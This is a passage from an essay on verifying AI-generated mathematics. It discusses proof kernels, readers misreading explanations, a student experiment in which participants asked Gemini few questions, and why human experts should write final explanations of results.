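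This argument goes too far for a short theorem. Programmers wrote the kernel's rules explicitly, so its meaning of "plus" isn't inferred from examples, and it would reject a step that used quus. People still have to go through Buzzard's four questions, but they don't have to read the formal proof. The argument still applies when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions that a model wrote.

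It applies best to explanations, which have no proof kernel to check them. A reader also has to guess a general idea from a few examples and may guess wrong, like the student who expected to add 1 regardless of the spacing. A teacher would probably notice this after one or two questions. Even if one model writes the explanation and another approves it, somebody still has to test the reader on a new case.

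### Mathematicians who learn from AI explanations

Idrissi does find models useful for explaining unfamiliar mathematics. This fits with the complaint about their exposition, because a reader in a chat can ask about whatever is unclear. Thurston observed that specialists can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, while the written paper takes hours or days to read. He thought this was partly because conversation goes both ways, which lets people concentrate on what needs the most attention. A chat with a model has some of that advantage, but only if the reader notices what is missing. In the student experiment, participants asked Gemini fewer than three questions on average, and some asked none.

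Boldt wants humans to write the final explanation, including the result's significance and its links to other problems, because experts still have a better overview of their field than models do. A group of experts did this for the unit distance counterexample in a companion article. Models can help, and Boldt notes that Tao and others used AI when they tried to explain the Jacobian counterexample.
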